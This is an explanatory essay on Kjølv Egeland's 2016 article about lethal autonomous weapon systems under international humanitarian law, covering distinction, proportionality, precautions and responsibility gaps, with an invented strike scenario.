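# Kjølv Egeland on autonomous weapons, humanitarian law and humanitarian disarmament

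## Who is Kjølv Egeland, and what was the debate he joined in 2016?

Kjølv Egeland is a Norwegian political scientist who works on nuclear disarmament, arms control and multilateral diplomacy. He is a senior research scientist at NORSAR, a research foundation outside Oslo that monitors nuclear tests. In 2016 he published *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian Law* in the *Nordic Journal of International Law*. Lethal autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Egeland argues that IHL's rules on attack are hard to turn into an algorithm and that IHL in many ways presupposes a responsible human agent.

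Most of what he has written since is about nuclear weapons.

### Career and main works

Egeland took a bachelor's degree in international relations and an MPhil in peace and conflict studies, both at the University of Oslo, and spent time at the Freie Universität Berlin, according to a short biography from Medact, a British charity of health workers. The biography also lists him at the Center for International Humanitarian Law of the International Law and Policy Institute in Oslo. He was an adviser at the institute from 2013 to 2017, according to *Kjølv Egeland*, his author page at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. So the article on autonomous weapons dates from his years among specialists in the law of war, though his own degrees are in politics, not law.

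His doctorate overlapped with that job. He completed it in 2018 at Wadham College, Oxford, with a thesis called "The Road to Prohibition: Nuclear Hierarchy and Disarmament, 1968–2017". States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, the last year the thesis covers. He then spent four years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for International Studies of Sciences Po in Paris, according to Paris IAS's *Kjølv Egeland*. He held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie post there, in a programme called Nuclear Knowledges, and taught international security, according to Just Security's *Kjølv Egeland*. A notice from those years, *Kjølv Egeland Awarded the Ingrid Aune Memorial Prize*, lists his interests as nuclear discourse and politics, the philosophy of international law, and ideology critique. His interest in the philosophy of international law is perhaps the best clue to why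 someone with his training would write about what humanitarian law presupposes.

Egeland works mostly among seismologists at NORSAR, the foundation that serves as Norway's national data centre for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. His own work is in policy analysis, which the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Norsar* describes as a growing sideline there. Since 2023 he has also sat on the Norwegian delegation to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of states that studies how inspectors could confirm that a country has dismantled its warheads.

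Egeland's recent work covers the same subjects. *The Struggle for Abolition* (2025) is his history of multilateral nuclear disarmament diplomacy from the 1960s onwards. In November 2025 he wrote in the newspaper *Aftenposten* about American signals that nuclear testing might resume. The European Leadership Network also published his policy brief with Ben Dando and Sebastian Schutte on using seismic and acoustic sensors to monitor a ceasefire in Ukraine.

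| Year | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "A 'Legal Gap'? Nuclear Weapons Under International Law" (co-author) | Article, *Arms Control Today* |
| 2016 | *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian Law* | Article, *Nordic Journal of International Law* |
| 2018 | "The Road to Prohibition" | Doctoral thesis, Oxford |
| 2019 | "Oslo's 'New Track': Norwegian Nuclear Disarmament Diplomacy, 2005–2013" | Article, *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament* |
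| 2020 | "Spreading the Burden: How NATO Became a 'Nuclear' Alliance" | Article, *Diplomacy & Statecraft* |
| 2020 | "Who Stole Disarmament?" | Article, *International Affairs* |
| 2021 | "The Ideology of Nuclear Order" | Article, *New Political Science* |
| 2021 | "Nuclear Weapons and Adversarial Politics" | Article, *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament* |
| 2021 | "European Nuclear Weapons?" (with Benoît Pelopidas) | Article, *European Security* |
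| 2021 | "A Theory of Nuclear Disarmament" | Article, *Contemporary Security Policy* |
| 2023 | "Climate Security Reversed" | Article, *Environmental Politics* |
| 2025 | *The Struggle for Abolition* | Book, Routledge |

Ten of these twelve works concern nuclear weapons, including all seven articles from 2019 to 2021, which are listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds. The 2016 article is his main known publication on autonomous weapons. Still, the LAWS & War Crimes Project (2019), at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, put it on its reading list beside much longer works by American and British law professors.

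### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines autonomous weapons. The usual definition is the one that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, presented to the Human Rights Council. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) describes robotic weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". He noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch had endorsed this definition, though the two agreed on little else about these weapons.

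People still program an autonomous weapon's goals and decide to switch it on, which Heyns calls the "wider loop", but nobody approves the particular target at the moment of attack. Weapons are commonly classified by the operator's role. With a human "in the loop", as with the armed drones of the 2010s, a person decides to fire, even if from far away. With a human "on the loop", the machine chooses and a person watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", the machine chooses and nobody is watching. Heyns doubted that having a human "on the loop" would work in practice. If a machine decides in nanoseconds and its supervisor cannot get the information behind the decision, the supervisor has little real power to override it.

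A second distinction is between automatic and autonomous systems. An automatic system operates in a structured and predictable setting, while an autonomous one operates in an open and changing setting and may therefore act unpredictably. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2016) classes landmines as automatic because they react to a simple threshold. It also classes the Goalkeeper, a Dutch ship-mounted gun that shoots at incoming missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome as automatic.

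Some weapons already in use were close to being autonomous. South Korea had placed sentry guns made by Samsung in the demilitarised zone on its northern border. One of the developers recalled that the original version could fire by itself, and that the customers had asked for safeguards because they feared a mistake. In the version that Human Rights Watch described, the gun detected movement and alerted soldiers in a command centre, who decided whether to shoot. Only a setting kept it from being an autonomous weapon. In November 2015 the United States still declared that there was "broad agreement" that lethal autonomous weapon systems did not exist, but that agreement depended on not counting defensive systems.

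Heyns also warned that "autonomy" in this sense has nothing to do with free will or moral agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers itself around a chair leg is autonomous to a small degree.

### The law such a weapon would have to obey

IHL, also called the law of armed conflict, applies once fighting has begun, regardless of who was right to start it. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018), an article in the *Oslo Law Review*, notes that international law neither defines autonomous weapons nor regulates them specifically, so the general rules on hostilities govern their use. Nobody in the diplomatic talks denies this, and SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, called it undisputed that the development and use of autonomous weapons must comply with IHL. It added that states still disagreed about how some of the rules apply. The dispute has therefore always been about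 what the rules require of a machine or its user.

Three rules on attack matter most here.

*Distinction* is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An artillery crew may shell a column of enemy tanks on a road. It may not shell the market in the next village, even if it believes that the villagers sympathise with the enemy. (A civilian who picks up a rifle and joins the fight loses this protection for as long as he takes part.)

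*Proportionality* is the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a sniper is firing from the roof of an apartment block where forty families are sheltering. The sniper is a lawful target, but an attacker who brought down the whole building to kill him would violate proportionality even while complying with the rule of distinction. Proportionality does not forbid all civilian deaths, and it does not specify how many would be excessive for a given military advantage.

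*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets, spare civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a pilot on the way to bomb a supposed troop truck sees children climb out of the back, the pilot must break off the attack, even if the order was lawful when the commander gave it. The same duty can affect when an attack takes place. If an arms factory is empty at night and a night raid would work as well, the attacker should go at night.

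All three rules apply to someone who has yet to act and knows only part of the situation. Proportionality depends on the harm and advantage the attacker expected, so the death toll does not determine whether an attack was lawful.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to check whether a new weapon is compatible with international law before they use it. Governments that opposed a new treaty could cite these reviews as the proper way to screen weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was concerned that if each state judges its own weapons, some will ban weapons that others permit.

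### The debate from 2012 to 2016

In the abstract of his article, Egeland introduces military robots as a practical issue "for the disarmament community". By 2016 much of that community worked under the heading of humanitarian disarmament, the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. Non-governmental organisations usually lead this work, and its model successes are the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. In 2016 Human Rights Watch counted three large campaigns of this kind under way, against explosive weapons in towns, for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and against "killer robots". Egeland's two subjects were thus related, and some of the same organisations worked on both.

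Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the most prominent case for autonomous weapons. In a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and a 2010 article on "ethical autonomy", he proposed that engineers could build the laws of war into a weapon's control software, and that such a weapon might behave better than human soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, and it does not take revenge. Arkin compared robots with real soldiers, who do commit war crimes. Others went further, and Heyns records the argument that rejecting the technology altogether could itself be a failure to protect life.

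On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in a report titled *Losing Humanity*. Restating its case in 2016, the organisation argued that it was not certain a machine could tell combatants from civilians. Programmers could hardly prepare one to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the possible situations are infinite in number. If a machine killed unlawfully, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer would all be likely to escape liability. Human Rights Watch also objected on principle to giving any machine the power to decide who dies. Heyns rightly separated this objection from doubts about whether robots can comply with the law. Better sensors and software could in time resolve those doubts but not the objection of principle, which critics held would stand even if the robots complied perfectly.

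Replies to the report came quickly, as shown by *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons on 21 November, two days after the report. Five days later the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman published a critique of the report; a later paper of theirs carries the subtitle "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". In *Out of the loop*, Michael Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, and Thurnher called the report "a scathing critique" and credited it with starting an important debate over the law. They held that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful, but not all.

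A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April 2013. The Campaign wanted a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. It did not oppose military uses of artificial intelligence as such. It preferred prohibition to regulation because it considered a ban clearer, easier to enforce and more stigmatising. In his report from the same month, Heyns recommended the more limited steps of national moratoria and a high-level panel to work out an international policy.

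Within about half a year, states had agreed to discuss the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. A protocol to the same convention had banned blinding lasers, which gave campaigners a precedent, though the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in November 2015 that it was a poor one. The first meeting of experts ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. Shortly before it, Marsh and Sandvik (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, described such a meeting as "the lowest rung of the UN ladder" because it produces only a report by its chair. More meetings followed in April 2015 and April 2016.

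Support for a ban grew quickly outside the talks but slowly among governments. The European Parliament voted for one by 534 to 49, and more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in July 2015. In 2016, Human Rights Watch listed only nine governments in favor: Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe. The list included none of the largest military powers, any one of which could block a treaty because the forum works by consensus. Participants in the talks broadly agreed that humans must keep some control over weapons, but not on how much or what kind. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts to continue the talks, but gave it no mandate to negotiate a ban.

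Egeland joined this debate with an article whose abstract summarizes both camps: those who expect robots to act more ethically than soldiers, and those who reply that robots will fail to tell soldiers from civilians and will make it easier to go to war. Both camps were largely predicting what machines would do. Egeland instead took what he calls "a bird's-eye look" at the law, asking what kind of decisions its rules require and who must make them. His first argument still involves some prediction, because whether an algorithm could make such decisions depends partly on what algorithms can do.

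## Can the rules of attack be written as an algorithm?

In the abstract of *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian Law*, Egeland first argues that it is hard to imagine an algorithm applying IHL, because distinction, proportionality and precautions all call for "what are arguably unquantifiable decisions". This account of his argument is based on the abstract and on later works that cite the article by page. His argument concerns the kind of decision the law requires, whereas supporters of a ban claim that such weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

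An algorithm is a procedure that takes in data, follows set steps and returns an answer. To turn a legal rule into one, a programmer needs inputs that a machine can measure and a line between what the rule permits and what it forbids. "Unquantifiable" might then mean that a number exists but is hard to obtain, like the number of people inside a windowless building. It might also mean that no number exists, because the law leaves the matter to somebody's judgement. Better sensors would help to count the people in the building but would not replace that judgement, so whether a rule can be written as an algorithm depends largely on how much of it is left to judgement.

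Lawyers took up Egeland's argument. Brenneke (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, cites him in at least fifteen notes. The notes refer to pages 101 and 102 on distinction, 104 on proportionality, and 106 on surrender and precautions, which suggests that Egeland covered the three rules in about six pages of a thirty-page article. Brenneke mostly cites him along with several others, as part of an established line of criticism, but cites him alone in four notes, two of them on proportionality. Brenneke concluded that autonomous weapons were incompatible with IHL "for the time being as well as the foreseeable future", and that humans must therefore stay in or on the loop.

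### Civilians, doubt and surrender

Where fighters wear no uniform, a civilian becomes a lawful target because of what he is doing, and sometimes why. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the case of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever his purpose, but he keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell the weapons. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does so.

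But a sentry with binoculars would not know the thief's motive either. The example shows that a relevant fact can be hard to observe, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to shoot. Schmitt and Thurnher stress this, pointing out that pilots routinely fire at targets beyond visual range and that people who do have the evidence in front of them can misread it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Egeland's argument is weakest on recognition, and Brenneke too thought research on distinction offered the most promising advances.

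Doubt is harder to deal with. If an attacker is unsure whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes that he is. Schmitt and Thurnher read this as barring an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, since some doubt is nearly always present. They suggest that software could score the doubt, for example by rating a child-sized target as less likely to be a combatant and one that has just launched a missile as more likely. If such a system reports a 90 per cent chance that a man is a fighter, and its percentages are reliable, ten of every hundred people with that score are civilians. The treaty gives no figure for how certain an attacker must be, and Schmitt and Thurnher say that he may tolerate more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area. Better sensors would produce fewer doubtful cases, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

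Another difficulty with surrender is that it has no agreed sign. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as an intention to surrender, while Canada and the United States take it only as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to aim it. Wounded men may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy line for help, and any of them may have been a lawful target a few seconds earlier. Brenneke thought that sensors for body temperature and heart rate would help with such cases but not solve them. Much of the difficulty is again recognition, and a machine might improve at that, but better recognition would not settle the meaning of a gesture on which governments disagree.

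### Military advantage and the word "excessive"

Proportionality is the best ground for Egeland's argument, because the rule compares two unlike things and gives no rate of exchange between them.

The American military already estimates civilian casualties with its "collateral damage estimate methodology", which takes account of a weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the likelihood that civilians are in nearby buildings and what those buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a weapon to do the same, and Brenneke agrees that software can already calculate expected harm. But the estimate does not establish whether an attack is lawful. The American military uses it to decide how senior the approving officer must be, and that officer then weighs the expected harm against the military advantage.

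The military advantage of an attack changes over the course of a war. Schmitt and Thurnher compare two attacks on the same command post, each expected to kill five civilians. The attack may bring a large advantage early in a conflict, but it brings much less when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops likewise brings a larger advantage than destroying the same tank far from the front. Software might forecast some of this, for instance that the loss of a bridge would delay enemy supplies by a day and a half, but the value of that delay depends on the commander's aims. Brenneke judged military advantage "too complex and subjective" for a machine, and cited Egeland and *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) on the subject.

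The remaining term, "excessive", is not defined in IHL. Brenneke looked it up in the Oxford dictionary and found "more than is necessary, normal, or desirable", which does not help a programmer. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that one cannot settle the matter by counting dead civilians against dead combatants. In terms of quantity, they write, one can say only that the law tolerates more expected harm as the expected advantage grows. A programmer could use that, but it gives only the direction of the relationship. One could try to take the missing scale from moral philosophy. Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, considers the role of utilitarianism, the doctrine associated with Jeremy Bentham that measures acts by the total good and harm they produce. A utilitarian can in principle put lives and victories on one scale, but the states that wrote the rule did not adopt such a scale.

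The rule on precautions also requires weighing. Attackers must do what is "feasible" to spare civilians, meaning what is practicable given all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a drone that could first narrow down the enemy's location. A commander need not send it if the risk of losing it outweighs the benefit of better identification, or if it would be more useful in other operations. The commander may have to weigh these considerations again when the facts change. On 12 April 1999, a NATO attack on a railway bridge at the Grdelica gorge in Serbia hit a civilian passenger train.

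### An illustration: a truck beside a market

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an autonomous aircraft is searching for a pickup truck that carries a mortar team. It finds a truck and estimates a 92 per cent chance that it is the target and an 8 per cent chance that it belongs to a trader carrying irrigation pipe. The truck is passing a crowded market, where a strike would kill an expected three civilians. In two minutes it should reach open road, where expected civilian deaths would fall to 0.4, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it will turn into the side streets first and escape.

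Software could in principle produce every one of those numbers. To get from them to a decision, it needs a rule such as

*strike only if h ≤ t × a*

where *h* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *a* is the military value of the truck on some scale, and *t* is the number of deaths that the attacker will accept for each unit of value. Say that *t* is 1. If the mortar team is leaving a front where the fighting has nearly stopped, a commander might put *a* at 2, and the aircraft may not strike beside the market. If the team is on its way to shell a surrounded platoon, the commander might put *a* at 4, and the strike passes. The truck looks the same from the air in both cases.

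Even then, the duty of precautions remains. Waiting would spare 2.6 expected lives but carry a 30 per cent risk of losing the mortar, and the figures in the example don't settle whether that risk makes the delay unfeasible. They also don't settle whether 92 per cent is certain enough. The aircraft can estimate *h*, and perhaps part of *a*. Somebody has to supply the rest, including *t*, the tolerable delay and the tolerable doubt.

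An army could choose the numbers itself. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military use of AI leads to a "mechanisation" and "objectivisation" of targeting law, whose elements are relatively indeterminate. If that is right, someone may still quantify a decision that has been called unquantifiable. They would be making a choice that the law left open, and may come to treat the result as a measurement.

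### Thresholds set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher would have a human supply these numbers before launch. A programmer could set a limit on collateral damage for each type of target, once a person had decided that the limit generally satisfies proportionality. Their example is a limit of one civilian death for an enemy tank, which they think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the conflict dies down so far that a tank no longer justifies any civilian death, the commander does not use the weapon. In other cases, the limit must be either very conservative or adjustable, by the operator before launch or remotely during the mission. They admit that choosing it would be "a very subjective endeavour", but the law also requires human commanders to be reasonable rather than precise.

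This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a weapon must work out proportionality for itself, but it answers Egeland less completely than it seems to. The ceiling in their example is *t × a* combined into a single number, which a human has chosen. The weapon only applies that human judgement, and they acknowledge that for the immediate future humans will continue to make "the actual proportionality decision". Both sides can accept that. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* treats the rules of attack as a matter for the discretion of a reasonable military commander, which must enter somewhere in the decision cycle. The two sides disagree about how early it can enter.

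The ICRC is much stricter on timing. Under its definition, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The user must therefore judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC adds that instructions given in advance are not enough precaution on their own, because the attacker must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It wants users to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

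Schmitt and Thurnher's remote adjustment would partly address this. But they also argue in the same article that armies will want autonomous weapons because an enemy can jam the link to the operator and combat may become too fast for people to follow. Nobody could adjust the ceiling remotely in those conditions. They also expect later systems to adjust it themselves, for example by accepting more civilian harm when a weapon finds a concentration of tanks instead of one. The machine would then be doing part of the weighing, though by a formula that its programmers had to write. They doubt that machines will soon be able to make robust assessments of military advantage on their own.

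Their other reply is that even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful where there are no civilians, such as against a tank formation in remote desert or when warships launch it on the high seas far from shipping routes, provided that its users can confine it to that area and, arguably, to a limited time. This defeats any claim that IHL already forbids all autonomous weapons. In the terms of the market example, *h* is zero in such places, so there is nothing to weigh. Egeland's argument survives, but it has no bearing on proportionality there. The duty to spare an enemy who surrenders still applies in the desert, for example when a crew climbs out of a burning tank with raised hands.

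Armies have mostly stayed close to these easy cases. In 2025 the ICRC found that they generally used autonomous weapons only against things like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians were absent and almost always with a human supervising. It proposes to make such limits binding by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. The truck beside the market would be off limits both because civilians are nearby and because a pickup is not military by nature, but a military objective only while fighters are using it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a later edition of the paper, warns of a trend towards looser constraints on where armies may use these weapons and against what targets.

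Like Egeland, the ICRC holds that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". But its reasoning relies at least as much on what the user cannot know when activating the weapon, a difficulty that would remain even if every term in the law were defined numerically.

### Would better AI answer the argument?

Human Rights Watch (2016) doubted that autonomous weapons could comply "reliably" with IHL. Better machines could prove that doubt wrong, but whether they could also disprove Egeland's claim depends on what he meant by an algorithm.

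If he meant a program in which somebody writes out each step, modern AI offers an obvious way round his argument. Nobody can write a formula for recognising a face, yet machines learn to do it from examples. One could similarly train a system on thousands of past and hypothetical attacks, each with a verdict from experienced commanders, and then test it on new cases. If it came to agree with the commanders as often as they agreed with one another, it would be applying "excessive" about as well as they do, though no one had ever defined the word. I think this is the most serious objection to the argument, and a more direct one than thresholds, because it applies even if nobody can write the formula down.

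An army can check a machine's casualty estimate against the actual casualties, but this does not show whether the machine's verdict on proportionality was right, because the rule concerns what the attacker expected. That verdict can be tested only against other people's opinions, and where reasonable commanders disagree, there may be no right answer for the machine to learn. Better AI could make its verdicts as acceptable as a good officer's. Whether the law also requires a person to reach the verdict is a question for Egeland's other argument, about human agency.

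Learning from examples also creates a legal problem that a simple threshold does not. A user who knows that a weapon's limit is one civilian per tank can foresee how the weapon will apply it. The ICRC considers the effects of weapons that use machine learning likely to be unpredictable, and it compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". It wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons. This would rule out a trained system of this kind unless its users could say beforehand what it would attack.

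## Does humanitarian law need a responsible human?

Egeland's second argument is that existing humanitarian law "in many ways presupposes responsible human agency", as the abstract of *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian Law* puts it. This argument would hold even if engineers disproved the first. If a weapon applied distinction, proportionality and precautions as well as the best officers do, and never made a mistake, it would still be unclear who had made the legal decision to attack and who would have to answer for it.

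Brenneke lists pages 107 to 116 of Egeland's article beside passages on accountability by Heyns and Human Rights Watch. In *Accountability for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems under International Humanitarian Law*, Hellestveit, who worked at the same Oslo institute as Egeland, cites the article for the point that nobody can hold an autonomous weapon accountable in the sense IHL requires. In the philosophical debate on responsibility gaps, page 112 is cited, along with Robert Sparrow's work, for the narrower claim that developers cannot be responsible for choices of the system that they could not have predicted.

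### Why the law seems to assume a person

The First Additional Protocol places the duty of precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, the ICRC reads all of IHL as addressed to the humans who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. The Second Additional Protocol, on civil wars, applies to an armed group only if the group is under "responsible command".

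Hellestveit explains how enforcement depends on a responsible human. The chain of command carries orders down and accountability back up. A soldier who breaks the rules can expect punishment from his own side. If the enemy captures him, he can expect a trial for grave breaches, which combatant immunity does not cover. She argues that the threat of punishment deters people only if it is immediately clear who is accountable for what. A machine does not fear trial, and it cannot intend or know anything in the sense a criminal court requires.

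Some rules also assume a human adversary. A soldier may not pretend to surrender or to be wounded in order to kill an enemy who holds his fire as a result. Hellestveit asks whether a soldier may do this to fool a machine. If he may not, the machine has a combatant's protection against treachery, even though it could never be tried for treachery itself. If he may, programmers will have reason to make weapons treat raised hands as a possible trick, and soldiers who really are surrendering will die. The treaties don't settle the issue, probably because their drafters had no reason to consider it.

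That supports Egeland's argument but also creates a difficulty for it. The drafters may have assumed human fighters only because there were no others, and that assumption does not prohibit other kinds. Sigrid Redse Johansen, who was Norway's acting Judge Advocate General when she wrote *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, notes that no rule requires humans to carry out an attack, and that dogs or dolphins may do it. She does find that the law requires human assessment, but only somewhere in the decision cycle.

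Johansen largely accepts Egeland's premise but denies that autonomous weapons threaten it. In her view they remain weapons, and calling them autonomous misleads people into expecting human behaviour from them. She places the duty to obey the law on the person using the machine, who chooses the category of target, the area and the ammunition, and so "a human being will always be accountable". This is a convincing account of who bears the duty, but whether a court could also find that person guilty depends on what he knew and intended.

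### One strike and the people behind it

The hypothetical aircraft searching for a mortar team's pickup truck has passed its legal review and tests, and it continues to learn in the field. It has learned to treat any long tubes in a truck bed as a mortar, which nobody foresaw. It fires on the trader carrying irrigation pipe, killing him and three people at the market before anyone can intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall 2019) tests the law with a similar case, in which no human meant any harm and everyone made the proper checks.

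Someone who causes deaths is guilty only if they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). The Statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter. McDougall explains that the war crime of attacking civilians requires the perpetrator to have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. The Statute's default rule for war crimes also excludes recklessness. Someone who did not mean to cause a death must at least have known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court has interpreted as "virtual certainty".

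An 8 per cent chance of hitting the wrong truck is far from near-certainty. Across fifty such strikes, if the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one wrong truck exceeds 98 per cent, though the chance for each strike is still 8 per cent. Whether near-certainty about a whole campaign would count is untested. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

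The *operator* would be guilty if he had deliberately set the aircraft to target civilians. On McDougall's reading, he could also be guilty of wilful killing if he launched it over a crowded district knowing that it could not reliably tell who was fighting. A power to veto strikes matters only if he can use it. If the aircraft fires within a second and he has no other source of information, he has made no decision about the truck that a court could judge.

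A *commander* can be liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is a much lower standard, close to negligence. But the aircraft is not a subordinate and has committed no crime for which he could share the blame. The legal scholar Peter Margulies would extend the doctrine to machines and require commanders to monitor them and review their output often. McDougall objects that even then, a commander with good test results would have had no reason to expect this strike. He would face a serious risk of liability if an earlier strike had revealed the fault and he had kept the aircraft flying.

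The *programmer* would be guilty if she had secretly written the software to target civilians, since she would then be using an innocent operator as her instrument. Without such malice, prosecutors would have to treat her as an accessory. McDougall cites two obstacles to this that Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack identified. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and she probably finished her work before this one began. She must also have acted for the purpose of helping the crime. McDougall adds that an accessory needs a principal offender, and there is none here.

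The International Criminal Court tries individuals, so it cannot try the *manufacturer* as a company. Survivors might sue the company for selling a defective aircraft or concealing a known fault. McDougall doubts that such suits would succeed more often than prosecutions, and most people who worry about the gap consider damages too mild a response to an unlawful killing.

McDougall finds no special problem with the last candidate, the *state*, because a state can breach international law without anyone having intended it. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that the state remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon's use. But she points to an older disagreement among lawyers about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the rule of distinction. In at least two cases, adjudicators have held that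 the rule includes a mental element. If they were right, the strike on the trader might not violate that rule at all. Compensating the victims would not settle the matter, because states often do so without admitting a breach.

Pacholska suggests that if armies ever field weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation, the machine's conduct should be treated like that of a state organ. The state would then be directly responsible for it, but no individual would be, and the deterrent that Hellestveit describes works on individuals.

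### How much of the gap is new?

Several lawyers deny that autonomous weapons could create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes unlawful harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Charles Dunlap argues that deploying a weapon one expects to attack unforeseeably is itself a punishable breach. McFarland argues that using a weapon is already illegal if nobody controls it well enough to take the required precautions, and that if somebody does, that person is accountable. His chapter *Accountability* also rejects the idea that autonomy creates a gap.

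This deals with careless deployment, which may well be the most common way for things to go wrong, but it does not quite cover the case of the trader. McDougall replies that no testing is exhaustive and that the law cannot demand perfect accuracy from machines when soldiers also make mistakes. A commander could therefore lawfully deploy a weapon that then does something nobody predicted. Schmitt once dismissed robots that "go rogue" as a Hollywood invention, but he later wrote that an expert could not rule out very advanced systems learning the wrong lesson.

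Kevin Jon Heller accepts the gap and asks why it should count against machines in particular. A soldier who fires on a car that he honestly takes for a tank is not a war criminal either. On his view, the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do. Bo answers that the existing gap is man-made, the result of laws aimed at intended harm, a lack of political will, and a targeting process in which each participant can believe that somebody else was at fault. Adding software brings in more participants, including those who label the training data. She also doubts that anyone can compare the error rates, since there are hardly any statistics on human targeting mistakes.

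Heller is right that a missing conviction proves little, and this would badly damage Egeland's argument if it were only about punishment. But the soldier who mistook the car for a tank did make a decision. His superiors can ask him what he saw, and they can retrain him or take him off duty. Investigators might learn more from the aircraft's logs than from the soldier's memory, but they would learn only how the strike came about, since nobody had judged the truck to be a lawful target.

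Perhaps it is a mistake to look for one responsible person. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, discusses responsibility that people hold jointly. The journal article *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could help with the responsibility gap, morally and potentially in law. Those who designed, approved and launched the aircraft might then share responsibility for deaths that none of them caused alone. This fits how armies work better than searching for one culprit does. A criminal court would still have to decide what each defendant had known and done.

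### A machine that obeys every rule

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) grant that autonomous weapons may follow IHL more strictly than soldiers do, but still object to them. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not oblige anyone to make them. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier washing at a stream, but may also let him live. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that this freedom not to use force is fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war, whereas an autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows.

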